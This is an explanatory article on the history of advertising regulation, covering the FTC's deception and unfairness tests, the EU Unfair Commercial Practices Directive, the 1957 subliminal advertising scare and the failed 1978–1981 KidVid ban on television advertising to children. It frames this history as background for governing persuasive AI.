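# How advertising regulation handled new persuasion technologies, and what it offers for governing persuasive AI

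## What powers did regulators have over advertising before each new technology arrived?

Advertising regulation is the body of statutes, court rulings and industry codes that limits how sellers may persuade buyers. Since the 1950s it has dealt with a series of persuasion technologies, meaning new media or techniques for changing what people believe, want or buy: subliminal messages, television commercials for children, mass cigarette marketing, and advertisements that companies choose for each person using records of their behavior. The latest is conversational AI, software that answers people in dialogue. Regulators usually began with general powers over advertising rather than a law written for the new technology, and those powers shaped much of what followed.

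*Persuasion* is any attempt to change what somebody believes, wants or buys. Most of it is harmless, like a greengrocer putting the ripest strawberries at the front of the stall. *Deception* gives people a false belief that matters to their choice, as when a dealer tells a buyer that a crashed car has never been in an accident. *Manipulation* bypasses or impairs a person's judgement, and can do so without a false statement. For example, a funeral director might steer a family towards the most expensive coffin an hour after the death, while they can barely think. Lawyers largely agree on how to define deception but not manipulation, and US advertising law has no general ban on manipulation under that name.

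### Who could act

Congress set up the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to police competition, and the statute at first banned only "unfair methods of competition". A 1938 amendment added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and that ban, in section 5 of the FTC Act, is still the agency's main power over advertising. Congress left the wording vague on purpose. In a 1980 letter to two senators, the FTC recalled that legislators in 1914 had said defining every unfair practice would be "an endless task". The vague wording let the agency act against practices that nobody had foreseen, but it also left open how much the agency had to prove.

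The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had a less precise power, which came from licensing broadcasters. Since the Communications Act of 1934, every licence holder has had to serve the "public interest, convenience and necessity", a phrase that Congress never defined. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1943 that the FCC could revoke a licence or refuse to renew it. In principle, the FCC could therefore act against a television commercial without proving it false. But according to the Advisory Committee on Public Interest Obligations of Digital Broadcasters' *The Public Interest Standard in Television Broadcasting*, it could not censor stations and could influence content only in the most general way. In its 1946 Blue Book, the FCC listed limits on excessive advertising among the things it would look for when renewing licences, but it never ratified these guidelines and they had no legal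 force. In the 1980s it dropped its limits on advertising time and made renewal almost automatic, so it had lost most of the power it held in the 1950s by the time advertising moved online.

A binding rule is a legal duty or ban with penalties for breaking it. The Blue Book was not a binding rule, and neither is a policy statement. A policy statement gives only an agency's view of how it uses its powers, which is how the FTC describes its own statements in its *Statement of Enforcement Principles Regarding "Unfair Methods of Competition"*. An agency can still sue a company that ignores a policy statement, but it has to prove that the company broke the underlying statute.

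Self-regulation means that an industry writes and enforces its own codes. Industries often turn to it when they face the threat of official rules. After the Blue Book, for example, the National Association of Broadcasters, a trade body, strengthened its voluntary code. The United Kingdom has relied on self-regulation more than most countries. Its advertising industry founded the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) in 1962 and funds it through a levy on advertising spending. The ASA rules on complaints under codes that industry committees write. It cannot fine anyone, but it publishes its rulings, asks media owners to refuse advertisements that break the codes, and can refer cases it cannot resolve to trading standards officers, who enforce consumer law. Since 2004 it has regulated television and radio advertising under contract to the broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, whose licences require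 stations to comply.

American regulators have been warier of industry codes. The FTC does not promise to defer to a self-regulatory body's findings, and it warns in its *Statement of Policy Regarding Comparative Advertising* that it may challenge codes that stop advertisers from comparing their products with a rival's.

In the European Union, the European Commission proposes legislation and publishes guidance on it, while national authorities and courts decide whether a particular advertisement breaks the law. The Commission says its guidance on unfair commercial practices is not legally binding.

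### What the FTC has to show

The tests the FTC now uses date from the 1970s and 1980s, so a regulator who met a new technique in the 1950s had little more than the broad wording of section 5. An invented advertisement shows how the tests differ. A company sells a bedside lamp through a late-night television commercial, in which an actor in a white coat promises that the lamp is "clinically proven" to halve the time it takes to fall asleep. The commercial says the offer ends "tonight", but the same offer ran yesterday and will run tomorrow. The company also charges buyers monthly for replacement filters, and they can cancel only by writing to an office that rarely answers.

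The FTC (1983) set out its deception test in a letter to a congressional committee chairman. What a seller says, leaves out or does counts as deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer in that situation and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. The agency need not prove that the advertisement fooled anyone. It looks at the overall impression, so small print may not correct a false headline, and when a seller targets a particular group, it asks how a reasonable member of that group would react. It presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material.

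Under this test, the FTC generally leaves alone obvious exaggeration, which lawyers call puffery, and subjective claims about taste or feel. A seller is also not liable for every odd reading of an advertisement, and the letter illustrates this by quoting a 1963 decision on the few people who may think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Under an older formula, an advertisement needed only a "tendency or capacity" to deceive, and two commissioners dissented from the 1983 letter. The FTC still uses the newer test. It restated the test for advertisements that look like other content (FTC, 2016), and in July 2026 it proposed that companies that steer AI outputs to comply with state laws may be engaging in deception, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. In the lamp commercial, "clinically proven" is an express claim about health, so the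 FTC would presume that it matters to buyers and would ask how a reasonable person who cannot sleep would understand it.

The agency can act against some claims without showing that they are false. Under the substantiation duty, announced in its 1972 Pfizer decision, an advertiser must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it. A company that publishes a claim without one breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true, although the FTC said in its 1984 policy statement that prosecuting such a company is often inappropriate. How much evidence is reasonable depends on the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of the research and how much evidence experts in the field expect. An advertiser that mentions a level of proof must have at least that much. The lamp company therefore needs its clinical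 trials on file before the first broadcast, and running a trial afterwards will not undo the violation.

Substantiation requires the seller, rather than the agency, to do the research, so it takes comparatively few of the agency's resources. It applies only to objective claims, express or implied. A commercial that sold the lamp with a jingle and a handsome bedroom might contain no such claim.

A practice can be unfair without involving any falsehood. Under the FTC's 1980 letter, a practice is unfair if it causes consumers a substantial injury that they could not reasonably have avoided and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety. A small loss for each of many people can be enough, but emotional harm ordinarily is not. One of the letter's examples is a furnace company whose servicemen took customers'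 furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy parts or services. The lamp's cancellation procedure is a milder case. It results in small charges for thousands of people, has no evident benefit for anyone except the seller, and leaves customers no practical way out when their letters go unanswered.

This test replaced a looser one. From 1964 the FTC had also asked whether a practice offended public policy or was immoral, and the Supreme Court quoted those criteria with apparent approval in 1972. The agency's use of them over the next few years, including its attempt to restrict children's television advertising, angered Congress. The 1980 letter made consumer injury the main criterion and dropped immorality as a separate ground, and Congress wrote the three-part test into statute in 1994. A later FTC account calls the 1970s practice a misuse of the unfairness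 power, but also criticises the agency for almost entirely avoiding that power in the 1990s.

These tests are awkward to apply to manipulation. The 1980 letter mentions sellers who "exercise undue influence over highly susceptible classes of purchasers", and its example is the promotion of fraudulent cures to cancer patients. But in a footnote the agency concedes that undue influence in advertising is hard to define, and it limits itself to practices close to coercion that cause significant injury. A truthful commercial, repeated endlessly, will normally pass all of these tests even if it makes people want something they would not otherwise have wanted.

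### Why US law came to police mainly falsehood

That result reflects an old argument about what advertising does. One view is that it persuades people, using repetition and imagery to create wants and make buyers prefer a brand for reasons that have little to do with the product. The other is that it informs buyers about what products exist, what they cost and what they do. If advertising only informs, it can harm a market only when it is false or misleading.

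From the 1950s to the 1970s, the FTC acted on the persuasion view of advertising. *The Obsolescence of Advertising in the Information Age* (Woodcock, 2018) recounts how the agency brought antitrust cases against large advertisers, including Procter & Gamble and Kellogg, over advertising that was neither false nor misleading. In 1967 the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's challenge to Procter & Gamble's purchase of the bleach maker Clorox, and Justice Douglas wrote of advertising that would "imprint" the brand in the consumer's mind.

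Economists, many of them at the University of Chicago, were by then arguing for the information view, and the FTC's research began to support them. According to MacLeod, Brunins and Kertesz in *Three Rules and a Constitution*, the agency found that advertising could lower prices, then prosecuted competitors for suppressing it. In 1976 the Supreme Court cited an FTC staff report when it gave advertising First Amendment protection in a case about drug prices. The FTC ended its remaining antitrust cases against advertising in the early 1980s.

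The two accounts agree on these events but disagree on whether the change was wise. MacLeod, a former FTC bureau director who wrote with colleagues at a law firm, treats it as the agency learning some economics. Woodcock thinks it was a mistake. He argues that buyers can now learn far more about a product by searching online than from any advertisement, so if advertising mainly informed buyers, spending on it should have collapsed, as spending on newspaper classifieds did. Because overall spending held up, he concludes that advertising changes preferences, which lets a seller with a strong image beat a seller with a better product.

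The inference is suggestive but not conclusive, since people don't search for products they have never heard of. A harder objection is that regulators may not be the right people to judge preferences. In one of the old cases, about the lemon juice brand ReaLemon, a dissenting judge did not think it was the FTC's job to decide which consumer preferences are "rational". Checking whether a preference is rational is also less straightforward than checking a claim against the facts.

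The Constitution now favours the information view. The leading test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation, Appellant, v. Public Service Commission* (1980). New York's utility regulator had banned electric companies from promoting the use of electricity during the fuel shortage of 1973, and kept the ban after the shortage eased. The U.S. Supreme Court struck it down. Commercial speech, it held, has less protection than other speech, and that protection rests on advertising's "informational function". A court asks:

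1. Does the speech concern a lawful activity, and is it free of anything misleading? If not, the First Amendment does not protect it.
2. Is the government's interest substantial?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
4. Is the restriction no more extensive than necessary?

New York failed the fourth step. The Court softened that step in 1989 and now requires a reasonable fit between aim and means, but the government still has to justify the restriction.

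American regulators can restrict false advertising much more easily than true advertising. Suppose a state banned all late-night commercials for sleep lamps because tired people make bad purchases. If a commercial made a false clinical claim, it would have no protection, and the state would win at once. If the claim were true, the state would need evidence that the ban would prevent bad purchases. It would also have to explain why a right to cancel within a week, which would leave the commercial on the air, would not work nearly as well.

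### The European directive

Under the general clause of the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), a practice is unfair if it meets two conditions. It must be contrary to "professional diligence", roughly the care an honest trader would take, and it must materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour or be likely to. A practice distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a choice they would not otherwise have made. The clause comes closer to a ban on manipulation than anything in section 5, and it does not require proof of substantial injury.

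Under the general clause are two narrower prohibitions, one on misleading practices, including a failure to make commercial intent clear, and one on aggressive practices, which work through harassment, coercion or undue influence. A blacklist, originally of 31 items, covers practices that are unfair in all circumstances, such as posing as a consumer or urging children directly to buy. It includes the lamp's false "tonight" deadline, so an authority would have to prove only that the deadline was false. The obstructive cancellation procedure could count as aggressive. To act against the choice of a late-night slot, the authority would need the general clause. It would have to show both a lack of professional diligence and a likely effect on decisions, judged if necessary from the viewpoint of sleepless people as a vulnerable group.

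Under the directive, national courts and authorities can stop a practice without proof of actual loss or of intent. They can also demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader produces none, a rule similar to the American substantiation duty but less strict. The directive also gives some force to self-regulation, because a trader who advertises that it follows a code and then breaks a firm commitment in it may be misleading consumers. It does not restrict ordinary brand-building or obvious exaggeration, and it covers only commercial practices, not political persuasion.

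The European Union amended the 2005 directive in 2024, mainly on environmental claims and the durability of goods, and member states have had to apply the changes since 27 September 2026. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), still a proposal, would replace the directive but keep its general clause and blacklist.

When a new persuasion technology appeared, the reach of regulators' powers over advertising depended on three things. The trigger was the event or finding that put the technology on a regulator's agenda, such as a newspaper scare or a medical report. The evidence standard was what someone had to show, and who had to show it, before a restriction could take effect and survive in court. The institution was the body that acted, using the tools it had, which might include withholding a licence, bringing a case or writing a rule, or might be limited to an industry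 code.

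## Why was subliminal advertising restricted without proof that it worked?

The push for restrictions began on 12 September 1957, when James Vicary, a market researcher, announced at a press conference that he had raised a cinema's snack sales with *subliminal* messages, which are too brief or too faint for people to notice. By November the main American broadcasters' association had asked its members to keep the technique off the air, and official restrictions followed in the United States and Europe. Nobody had shown that the technique worked, and Vicary gave up his claim in 1962, before any of the binding rules existed.

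### The Fort Lee test

*How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research* (Messaris, 2013) retells Vicary's claim that he had installed a tachistoscope, a device that can project an image for a tiny fraction of a second, in a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. During the film, he said, it alternated between "eat popcorn" and "drink Coca-Cola", flashing one message every five seconds for 1/3000 of a second. A film of just under two hours would have carried about 1,400 flashes, totaling less than half a second of exposure. After six weeks, Vicary said, sales of Coca-Cola had risen by 18.1% and sales of popcorn by 57.5%.

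Vicary published no data and had no control group, so even honest figures could not have shown whether a rise in sales came from the flashes or from something else, such as hot weather or a hungrier crowd. The film was later named as *Picnic*, which may itself have encouraged people to buy popcorn. He put the audience at 45,699, or more than a thousand people a day in one suburban cinema. The historian Charles Acland suspects that this number was a "wild estimate".

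People were ready to believe Vicary. Pratkanis (1992), in *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion*, recalls that brainwashing was on the public's mind in the years after the Korean War. Vance Packard's bestseller *The Hidden Persuaders*, published earlier in 1957, described motivational research, in which advertisers used psychology to find out why people really bought things and then wrote advertisements to match. Packard profiled Vicary, who was then known for measuring how often women blinked while shopping. According to Elliston, in *The Subliminal Scares*, Packard warned that such appeals mostly worked "beneath our level of awareness", even though people could see the advertisements themselves. Vicary's invisible flashes gave readers a much simpler version of the same fear.

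The press was furious. *The Nation* called subliminal advertising the most alarming discovery since the Gatling gun, and the *Christian Century* told readers to buy only brands that carried a sworn promise not to use it. Representative William Dawson of Utah, who led the campaign against it in Congress, feared that a totalitarian government could use it for propaganda.

Attempts to repeat the result failed. The Psychological Corporation, a large research firm, ran a controlled version and found no rise in sales of either product. In 1962 Vicary told the trade paper *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little data to mean anything. *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, from the 4A's, the advertising agencies' trade association, reports that he repeatedly changed his story and finally admitted making up the results, and that some critics doubted he had run the test at all.

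### Who acted, and whom the measures bound

| Date | Measure | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | US broadcasters' association asks stations to refrain | Nobody |
| Late 1957 | FCC notice urging caution | Nobody |
| 1958 | Ban in the US broadcasters' television code | Stations that subscribed to the code |
| 1958 | Ban by the UK's Institute of Practitioners in Advertising | Its member agencies |
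| 1964 | UK Television Act | Commercial television, by statute |
| January 1974 | FCC notice calling the practice contrary to the public interest | Nobody directly, but it could count against a station's licence |
| 1984 | US federal rule on alcohol advertising | Alcohol advertisers, by regulation |
| 1989 | European directive on television | Member states, which had to write the ban into national law |

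In 1957 neither of the American regulators, the FCC and the FTC, had an obvious power to restrict subliminal advertising. That November, the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting (1957) reported that about 20 members of Congress had written to the FCC about it. The FCC's chairman, John Doerfer, replied that the agency could not censor broadcasts but could weigh a station's advertising at renewal, and he doubted that it had full jurisdiction. The FTC was interested in whether a hidden message disparaged a competitor or made untrue claims for a product, and "Eat popcorn" did neither.

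The broadcasters' association, then called the National Association of Radio and Television Broadcasters, moved faster. It asked its 300 member stations not to use the technique during its review. Its memo dealt with how the public would react and did not depend on whether the messages worked. The association expected "grave concern" over advertising that people could not consciously accept or reject, and it worried about advertisers' credibility. A few stations had already tried the method. Broadcasting reported in *New Subliminal Era Slips In While Audience Not Looking* that a television station in Maine had been experimenting with it for two months without the FCC's knowledge.

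In its own notice that autumn, the FCC only advised caution, which it said would show "proper regard for the public interest". Dawson pressed for a ban for months without success. In January 1958 Vicary came to Washington and showed Doerfer and several members of Congress part of a film with "Eat Popcorn" flashes in it. Senator Charles Potter said he thought he wanted a hot dog. *Printer's Ink*, another trade paper, joked that the officials had gone to see something invisible, had not seen it, and seemed satisfied. Vicary now called his invention "a very weak persuader". He said he would welcome regulation but fight an outright ban up to the Supreme Court.

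Congress never banned subliminal advertising. American broadcasters banned it in their television code in 1958, but a station could leave the code without losing its licence, and the broadcasters' association abandoned the code in the early 1980s after an antitrust case. In Britain, the advertising agencies' institute also began with a rule for its own members, and Parliament then made the ban binding on commercial television in 1964. The statute covered any technical device that "exploits the possibility" of influencing an audience without its being fully aware of what had happened, so a broadcaster could break the law with a message that influenced nobody. The Communications Act 2003 takes the same approach, and Ofcom can fine broadcasters that break the rule.

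The FCC returned to the subject after viewers complained to it and the FTC, around Christmas 1973, about a television commercial for Husker-Du, a children's memory game, that flashed the words "GET IT" on the screen. The law-review note *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages* reports the company's explanation that an "exuberant but misguided young man" at the production house had put them in. The company withdrew the commercial. On 24 January 1974 the FCC issued a public notice declaring subliminal broadcasts contrary to the public interest. It added that such broadcasts "clearly are intended to be deceptive", whether or not they had any effect.

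With that sentence the FCC made evidence about persuasion unnecessary. It treated the attempt to hide a message as wrong in itself, so an advertiser could not defend itself by showing that the message had failed. In 1974 the agency also did not have to show that a restriction would prevent any harm, because the Supreme Court did not extend First Amendment protection to advertising until 1976.

But the FCC did not write a rule. The entry on the subject in its published regulations, FCC's *Subliminal perception* (2019), contains no prohibition, only references to the 1974 notice and a 1977 information bulletin. The agency could also relax the policy. Time reported that it made an emergency exception for a Midwestern station, reportedly KAKE-TV in Wichita, Kansas, which broadcast a hidden message urging a murderer to contact the police chief. The murderer did not respond.

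The narrower American rule on alcohol was binding. Campaigners petitioned the federal alcohol regulator in 1979, when the writer Wilson Bryan Key was selling many books that claimed the word "sex" was hidden in the ice cubes of gin advertisements. The regulator held hearings in 1981 and prohibited subliminal techniques in alcohol advertising in 1984.

European law has the broadest ban. The 1989 directive on television provided that advertising "shall not use subliminal techniques". The ban is now in the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which also covers on-demand services and the advertising that video-sharing platforms sell. The directive does not define "subliminal" or require anyone to show that the techniques have an effect. The European Union's AI Act also uses the word.

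### What enforcement amounted to

The FCC's policy had its most public test during the 2000 presidential election, when the Republican National Committee ran a commercial attacking Al Gore's plan for prescription drugs under Medicare. During the line "bureaucrats decide", the fragment "RATS" appeared for one thirtieth of a second, in letters larger than any other word in the advertisement, according to PBS (2000). The commercial had been on the air for about two weeks when the Gore campaign drew attention to the flash. Republicans said it was there to make the commercial more visually interesting.

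Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and John Breaux, asked the FCC to investigate. The agency had power over the stations that broadcast the commercial but not over the party that made it. CBS News' *FCC Launches 'Rats' Hunt* reports that the agency wrote to 217 stations asking how often they had run the advertisement, whether anyone there had known about the word, and, if so, why they had broadcast it. Because the message was meant to escape notice, stations could be expected to answer that they had not known about it.

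The FCC's Enforcement Bureau dismissed the senators' request by letter in March 2001 (FCC, *Daily Digest*, 2001). No station was fined or lost its licence. CBS had told its readers that the FCC "bans" subliminal advertising, and many Americans believe the same. In practice the policy was a warning that a station might have trouble renewing its licence, and renewal was by then almost automatic.

### What experiments found

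The early broadcast trials were crude, but they did not support Vicary's claims. In 1956 the BBC flashed a four-word news item and invited viewers to identify it. Of the 430 who replied, 150 thought they had seen something and 20 got it right. In 1958 Canadian television flashed a message 352 times in half an hour, telling viewers to telephone. Calls did not increase, and many viewers wrote in to say they had felt hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had read about the popcorn. Two Indiana University researchers put hidden messages over a station's nightly film, one for a programme and one for a product, and found no sign that the messages persuaded the audience.

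In 1996 Charles Trappey published a meta-analysis that pooled 23 experiments on subliminal stimuli and consumer choice. The average correlation between exposure and choice was about 0.06, which means exposure accounted for about a third of one percent of the variation in people's choices. Trappey judged the effect negligible.

The best evidence that subliminal advertising can work comes from *Beyond Vicary's Fantasies* (2006), by Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus. They suspected that a hidden message might steer a want that a person already had, but could not create one. While 61 people did a visual task on a computer, the screen flashed 25 times, for 23 milliseconds each time, showing either "Lipton Ice", a brand of iced tea, or a meaningless string of letters. The participants then chose between Lipton Ice and a mineral water, and reported how thirsty they were. The brand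 name made thirsty people more likely to choose the iced tea but had little effect on the others. In a second experiment with 105 people, the researchers made some of them thirsty with a salty sweet and found the same pattern.

This effect is real, and it fits Vicary's 1957 statement to *Broadcasting Telecasting* that his messages could reach only people who were already receptive. But the experiment was very different from his cinema. Each flash was about 70 times as long as the ones he described. The participants were staring at the spot where the word appeared, and they chose between two drinks straight afterwards. A television viewer looks all over the screen and may not go shopping for days. Blackwell and Halasz, who reviewed four studies, similarly concluded that a hidden message might stir a basic drive such as thirst, but that there is minimal support for the idea that it sells a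 particular brand. Ornes (2008), in *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?*, was more impressed by the newer research and thought the technique "could very well work".

Even when studies find that subliminal advertising has an effect, they do not show that it works better than visible advertising. Messaris points out that these studies compare a hidden message with no message, not with the same message in plain view. He cites an experiment on product placement in a video game, in which obvious placement made a brand easier to remember without making it less appealing. If that holds more generally, advertisers gain nothing by hiding their messages.

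### Why the restriction was cheap

Hardly anyone lost money when regulators restricted the technique. Vicary's plan to build a business on his projector failed, and television could not reproduce what he claimed to have done. An American television frame lasts a thirtieth of a second, which is long enough for most people to notice a flash even if they cannot read it. Messaris demonstrated this by inserting Vicary's slogans into a clip from *Picnic* at that speed. His best guess for the number of Americans exposed to truly subliminal advertising since 1957 is zero. So no industry had sales to defend, and the rules did not face the lobbying and litigation that an established business can pay for.

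Broadcasters had their own reasons to want subliminal advertising banned. Stations sell audiences to advertisers, and viewers who suspect hidden commands may switch off. Any station that used the technique would keep the fee for itself while damaging the reputation of all the others. A shared ban solved that problem with almost no loss of revenue.

People also objected to the secrecy itself. According to the encyclopedia entry *Advertising, Subliminal*, people put up with ordinary advertising as unavoidable but have never accepted the hidden kind. Viewers can argue with a commercial, laugh at it or leave the room, but they cannot do any of these in response to a message they don't notice. This objection holds whether or not the message works, just as people object to a stranger reading their letters even if the stranger does nothing with what he learns.

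A Nevada court later came close to adopting that argument. Two families sued the heavy metal band Judas Priest, alleging that a hidden phrase on a record had caused their sons' suicide attempts. The judge held in 1989 that the First Amendment did not protect subliminal messages, because a listener who is unaware of a message cannot weigh it or answer it. But he decided for the band in 1990 because the research did not establish that such messages could cause behaviour that extreme. The lack of proof had not stopped him from denying hidden messages constitutional protection. The ruling came from a single trial court, and nobody has tested the FCC's policy in the same way.

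### Was it a moral panic written into law?

Snopes, the fact-checking site, takes the harshest view of the episode. It says officials spent a great deal of time and money protecting the public from something that "posed no danger to them", on a premise that was a lie from the start. The dates support this view, since the British statute, the FCC's 1974 notice and the European directive all came after Vicary, the technique's inventor, had admitted he had no evidence for it.

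The public may not have been as frightened as the press. In a May 1958 survey, Ralph Haber, a researcher at Yale, found that about 42% of people had heard of subliminal advertising. Half of those thought it ethical, and 69% said they would watch a programme even if they knew it contained hidden messages. Haber concluded that ordinary people were less worried than "the more intellectual writers".

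Acland is more sympathetic. He thinks people used the word "subliminal" to express a wider unease about new media they did not understand, and that this unease was reasonable even where the particular fear was not. That explains why the idea has lasted, but it is a weak argument for a ban. The FCC gave a better defence in 1974, that broadcasters should not hide messages from their audience. That reason holds even if experiments fail to show that the messages work.

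The panic did do harm by drawing attention to the wrong technique. Packard's complaint had been about motivational research, which large companies were paying for and which shaped advertisements that millions of people saw. Some practitioners oversold what they could do, but it was a working industry. None of the rules in the table covered it. An advertiser could still study people's anxieties in depth and exploit them in a commercial, provided the commercial stayed on screen long enough to be seen.

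## Why did the United States fail to ban television advertising to young children?

In 1978 the FTC proposed to ban all television advertising to young children, in a proceeding that became known as KidVid. Its staff had taken the objection to subliminal messages, that people cannot resist what they do not notice, and applied it to commercials in plain view. They reasoned that a four-year-old who does not know what a commercial is has no defence against it. *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (Westen, 2006) gives this account of the theory, and Westen ran the proceeding as a deputy director at the agency. The FTC gave up in 1981. By then Congress had taken away its main legal argument, and the agency's staff had concluded that young children did misunderstand advertising but that the staff could not write a workable ban.

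### From petitions about candy to a general ban

Petitions from campaigners in 1977 prompted the proposed ban. Action for Children's Television, a Boston group, asked the FTC to stop candy advertising aimed at children, and the Center for Science in the Public Interest asked for the same restriction on high-sugar snacks. According to UCSF's *FTC Children's Advertising*, an archive of the hearing records, the petitions concerned programmes made for children or with audiences that were at least half children. That December the head of the Food and Drug Administration wrote to the FTC in support, citing the risk to children's teeth.

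The staff went much further than the petitioners. In a 346-page report of February 1978, they proposed three measures:

1. a ban on all television advertising to audiences with a significant proportion of children too young to understand its selling purpose, which the staff took to mean under eight;
2. a ban on advertising the sugared foods most likely to rot teeth to audiences with a significant proportion of children aged eight to eleven;
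3. a duty on advertisers of other sugared foods to pay for health or nutrition messages to balance their commercials to those older children.

*Fairness and Unfairness in Television Product Advertising* (1978), a law-review note, records that the commissioners voted unanimously on 28 February to begin the rulemaking. When they published the proposals in April, they added four milder options, including limits on selling techniques and on the number of advertisements. But the attention went to the proposed ban on advertising to children under eight, which would have covered products such as dolls as well as sugary foods.

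The staff had reasons to be ambitious. Westen recalls that children aged two to eleven watched about 25 hours of television a week and saw at least 20,000 commercials a year, 7,000 of them for sugared products.

### Why the staff relied on unfairness

Deception, one of the FTC's two grounds for action, applied quite well to advertising aimed at the youngest children. A child who mistakes a cartoon tiger's praise of a cereal for a friend's advice is wrong about who is talking and why, even if every word about the cereal is true.

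Deception was a poor legal basis for the sugar measures. A ten-year-old knows that a cereal commercial is a commercial, and a commercial that shows children enjoying a bowl of cereal may contain nothing false. The Federal Trade Commission's staff argued instead that a ten-year-old could not weigh the pleasure of eating sugar now against tooth decay later. That is an argument about harm, so it belongs under unfairness. In 1978 the commission still used its older, looser unfairness test, which let it appeal to public policy as well as to injury. The staff said that an advertisement could be fair to adults and unfair to children, and pointed out that the law had long protected children from their own bad bargains, for example by letting them cancel contracts.

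This choice gave the staff more discretion but weaker legal support. Foote and Mnookin (1980), in *The "Kid-Vid" Crusade*, criticised the FTC for relying mainly on a standard with few precedents when deception was well established and had clearer limits. The staff also compared sugar commercials with cigarette commercials, arguing that each commercial did little harm but thousands together did a lot. In 1978, the Cato Institute's *The FTC and Children's Advertising* objected that the FTC had earlier distinguished cigarettes from candy because cigarettes did harm even in small amounts.

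### What children understand at different ages

Psychologists told the FTC that many children aged three to five thought the characters in commercials were real and lived inside the television set. Slightly older children said they could tell a commercial from a programme, but when researchers asked how, some answered that the commercial was funnier. Children did not understand that somebody was trying to sell them something until somewhere between the ages of six and eight.

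Other researchers found the change at about the same age. In 1974 Thomas Robertson and John Rossiter reported that about half of the first-graders they interviewed, and nearly all of the fifth-graders, recognised that commercials try to persuade. Interviews may underrate small children, who often know more than they can put into words. So in 1980 Thomas Donohue and two colleagues showed a cereal commercial to children aged two to six and asked them to point to a picture of what the advertiser wanted them to do. Most pointed to a mother and child in a supermarket. But they had only two pictures to choose from, and when Carole Macklin repeated the test with more pictures, most children chose wrongly.

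The staff's final report in 1981 lowered the age limit from under eight to six and under, describing children that young as unable to understand the persuasive bias in advertising and as trusting it indiscriminately. This finding about comprehension did not show that understanding advertising protects anyone from its influence. In a 2006 review of research on food advertising, Sonia Livingstone and Ellen Helsper found little sign that teenagers were less influenced than small children, although teenagers understand advertising far better. If they are right, advertising may influence children over six just as much, even though it is hard to sustain a claim that it deceives them.

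### The backlash

On 1 March 1978, the day after the commissioners' vote, a *Washington Post* editorial called the plan "a preposterous intervention" that would turn the FTC into "a great national nanny". The newspaper objected that the government would be protecting children from their parents' weaknesses. In a lecture, Michael Pertschuk (1981), the FTC's chairman at the time of the vote, said the editorial was so wounding because it came from the liberal establishment and not from an advertisers' lobby.

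Industry also lobbied against the proposal. Westen says companies raised $16 million to fight it, equal to a quarter of the FTC's budget. Makers of cereal, sugar, candy and toys joined the broadcasters, as did farmers who grew wheat for sugared cereals. Cigarette companies contributed too, although they did not advertise to children on television, because they expected to be the next target.

Three trade associations, joined by Kellogg, also sued to remove Pertschuk, who had spoken publicly about the harm he thought the commercials did. In 1978 a federal judge, Gerhard Gesell, disqualified him. According to a Cato Institute article, Gesell reasoned that because Congress had in 1975 required the FTC to make rules through hearings almost as formal as a trial, the chairman had to be as discreet as a judge. The D.C. Circuit reversed the ruling in *Association of National Advertisers, Inc. v.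 Federal Trade Commission* (1979), holding that courts should disqualify a commissioner from rulemaking only on clear and convincing proof of "an unalterably closed mind". Pertschuk then withdrew anyway to make sure the proceeding looked fair, which gave the advertisers the result they had sued for. In a separate 1979 opinion, Judge MacKinnon wrote that the FTC had begun the proceeding with what one might mildly call "a provocative staff report".

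Congress did more damage than the courts. The FTC needed Congress to renew its authorisation, which Riegel (1981), in *The FTC in the 1980's*, calls the agency's Achilles' heel. Funeral directors, insurers and other businesses under FTC scrutiny pressed Congress at the same time as the advertisers. In the spring of 1980 Congress let the agency's funding lapse, and the FTC briefly shut down. In his 2004 review, *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*, Beales, then head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, recalls newspaper stories about FTC lawyers packing their active files into boxes.

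President Carter signed the FTC Improvements Act on 28 May 1980. *The Effect of the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* (Kintner, Smith and Goldston, 1980) describes how it affected KidVid. The Act suspended the proceeding until the FTC published the text of a rule, and it required any such rule to be based on deception alone. It also barred new rules on unfair advertising until September 1982 and let the two houses of Congress jointly veto any FTC rule, a power the courts later struck down. The FTC could still bring a case against a particular advertisement as unfair, but the sugar measures, which depended on unfairness, no longer had a legal basis.

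### What the staff found in 1981

Ronald Reagan won the presidency that November, and by March 1981 the commission no longer had the votes for a rule. The staff still wrote a final report, drawing on 60,000 pages of comments and 6,000 pages of hearing transcripts. Westen describes it as a message in a bottle for later campaigners.

The FTC staff accepted that advertising to children of six and under was a legitimate cause for public concern, because those children could not evaluate it. But they also concluded that the FTC had, at that time, no workable way to deal with it through a rule. A disclosure would fail because a child who cannot evaluate a commercial cannot evaluate a warning attached to it. The remaining option was a ban, which required the staff to decide which commercials counted as advertising to young children.

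They first looked at who was watching. The table shows their results for network programmes alongside figures for commercials on local stations. The local figures come from *An Analysis of Exposure to Non-Network Television Advertising* (1978), which Beales wrote as an FTC economist.

| Children's minimum share of the audience | Network programmes covered, counting ages 2 to 6 | Share of children's exposure to local advertising covered, counting ages 2 to 11 |
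|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 23.3% |
| 30% | 1 | 47.3% |
| 20% | 24 | 57.8% |

The single programme was *Captain Kangaroo*, a well-regarded show that few people wanted to punish. A 20% threshold would have extended the ban to 24 programmes, most of them on weekend mornings, when only 13% of young children's viewing took place. Up to four-fifths of the audience for those programmes would have been older children and adults, to whom the reason for the ban did not apply. A ban covering one programme would have had almost no effect, while a ban covering 24 would have missed much of young children's viewing and still restricted advertising to many older viewers.

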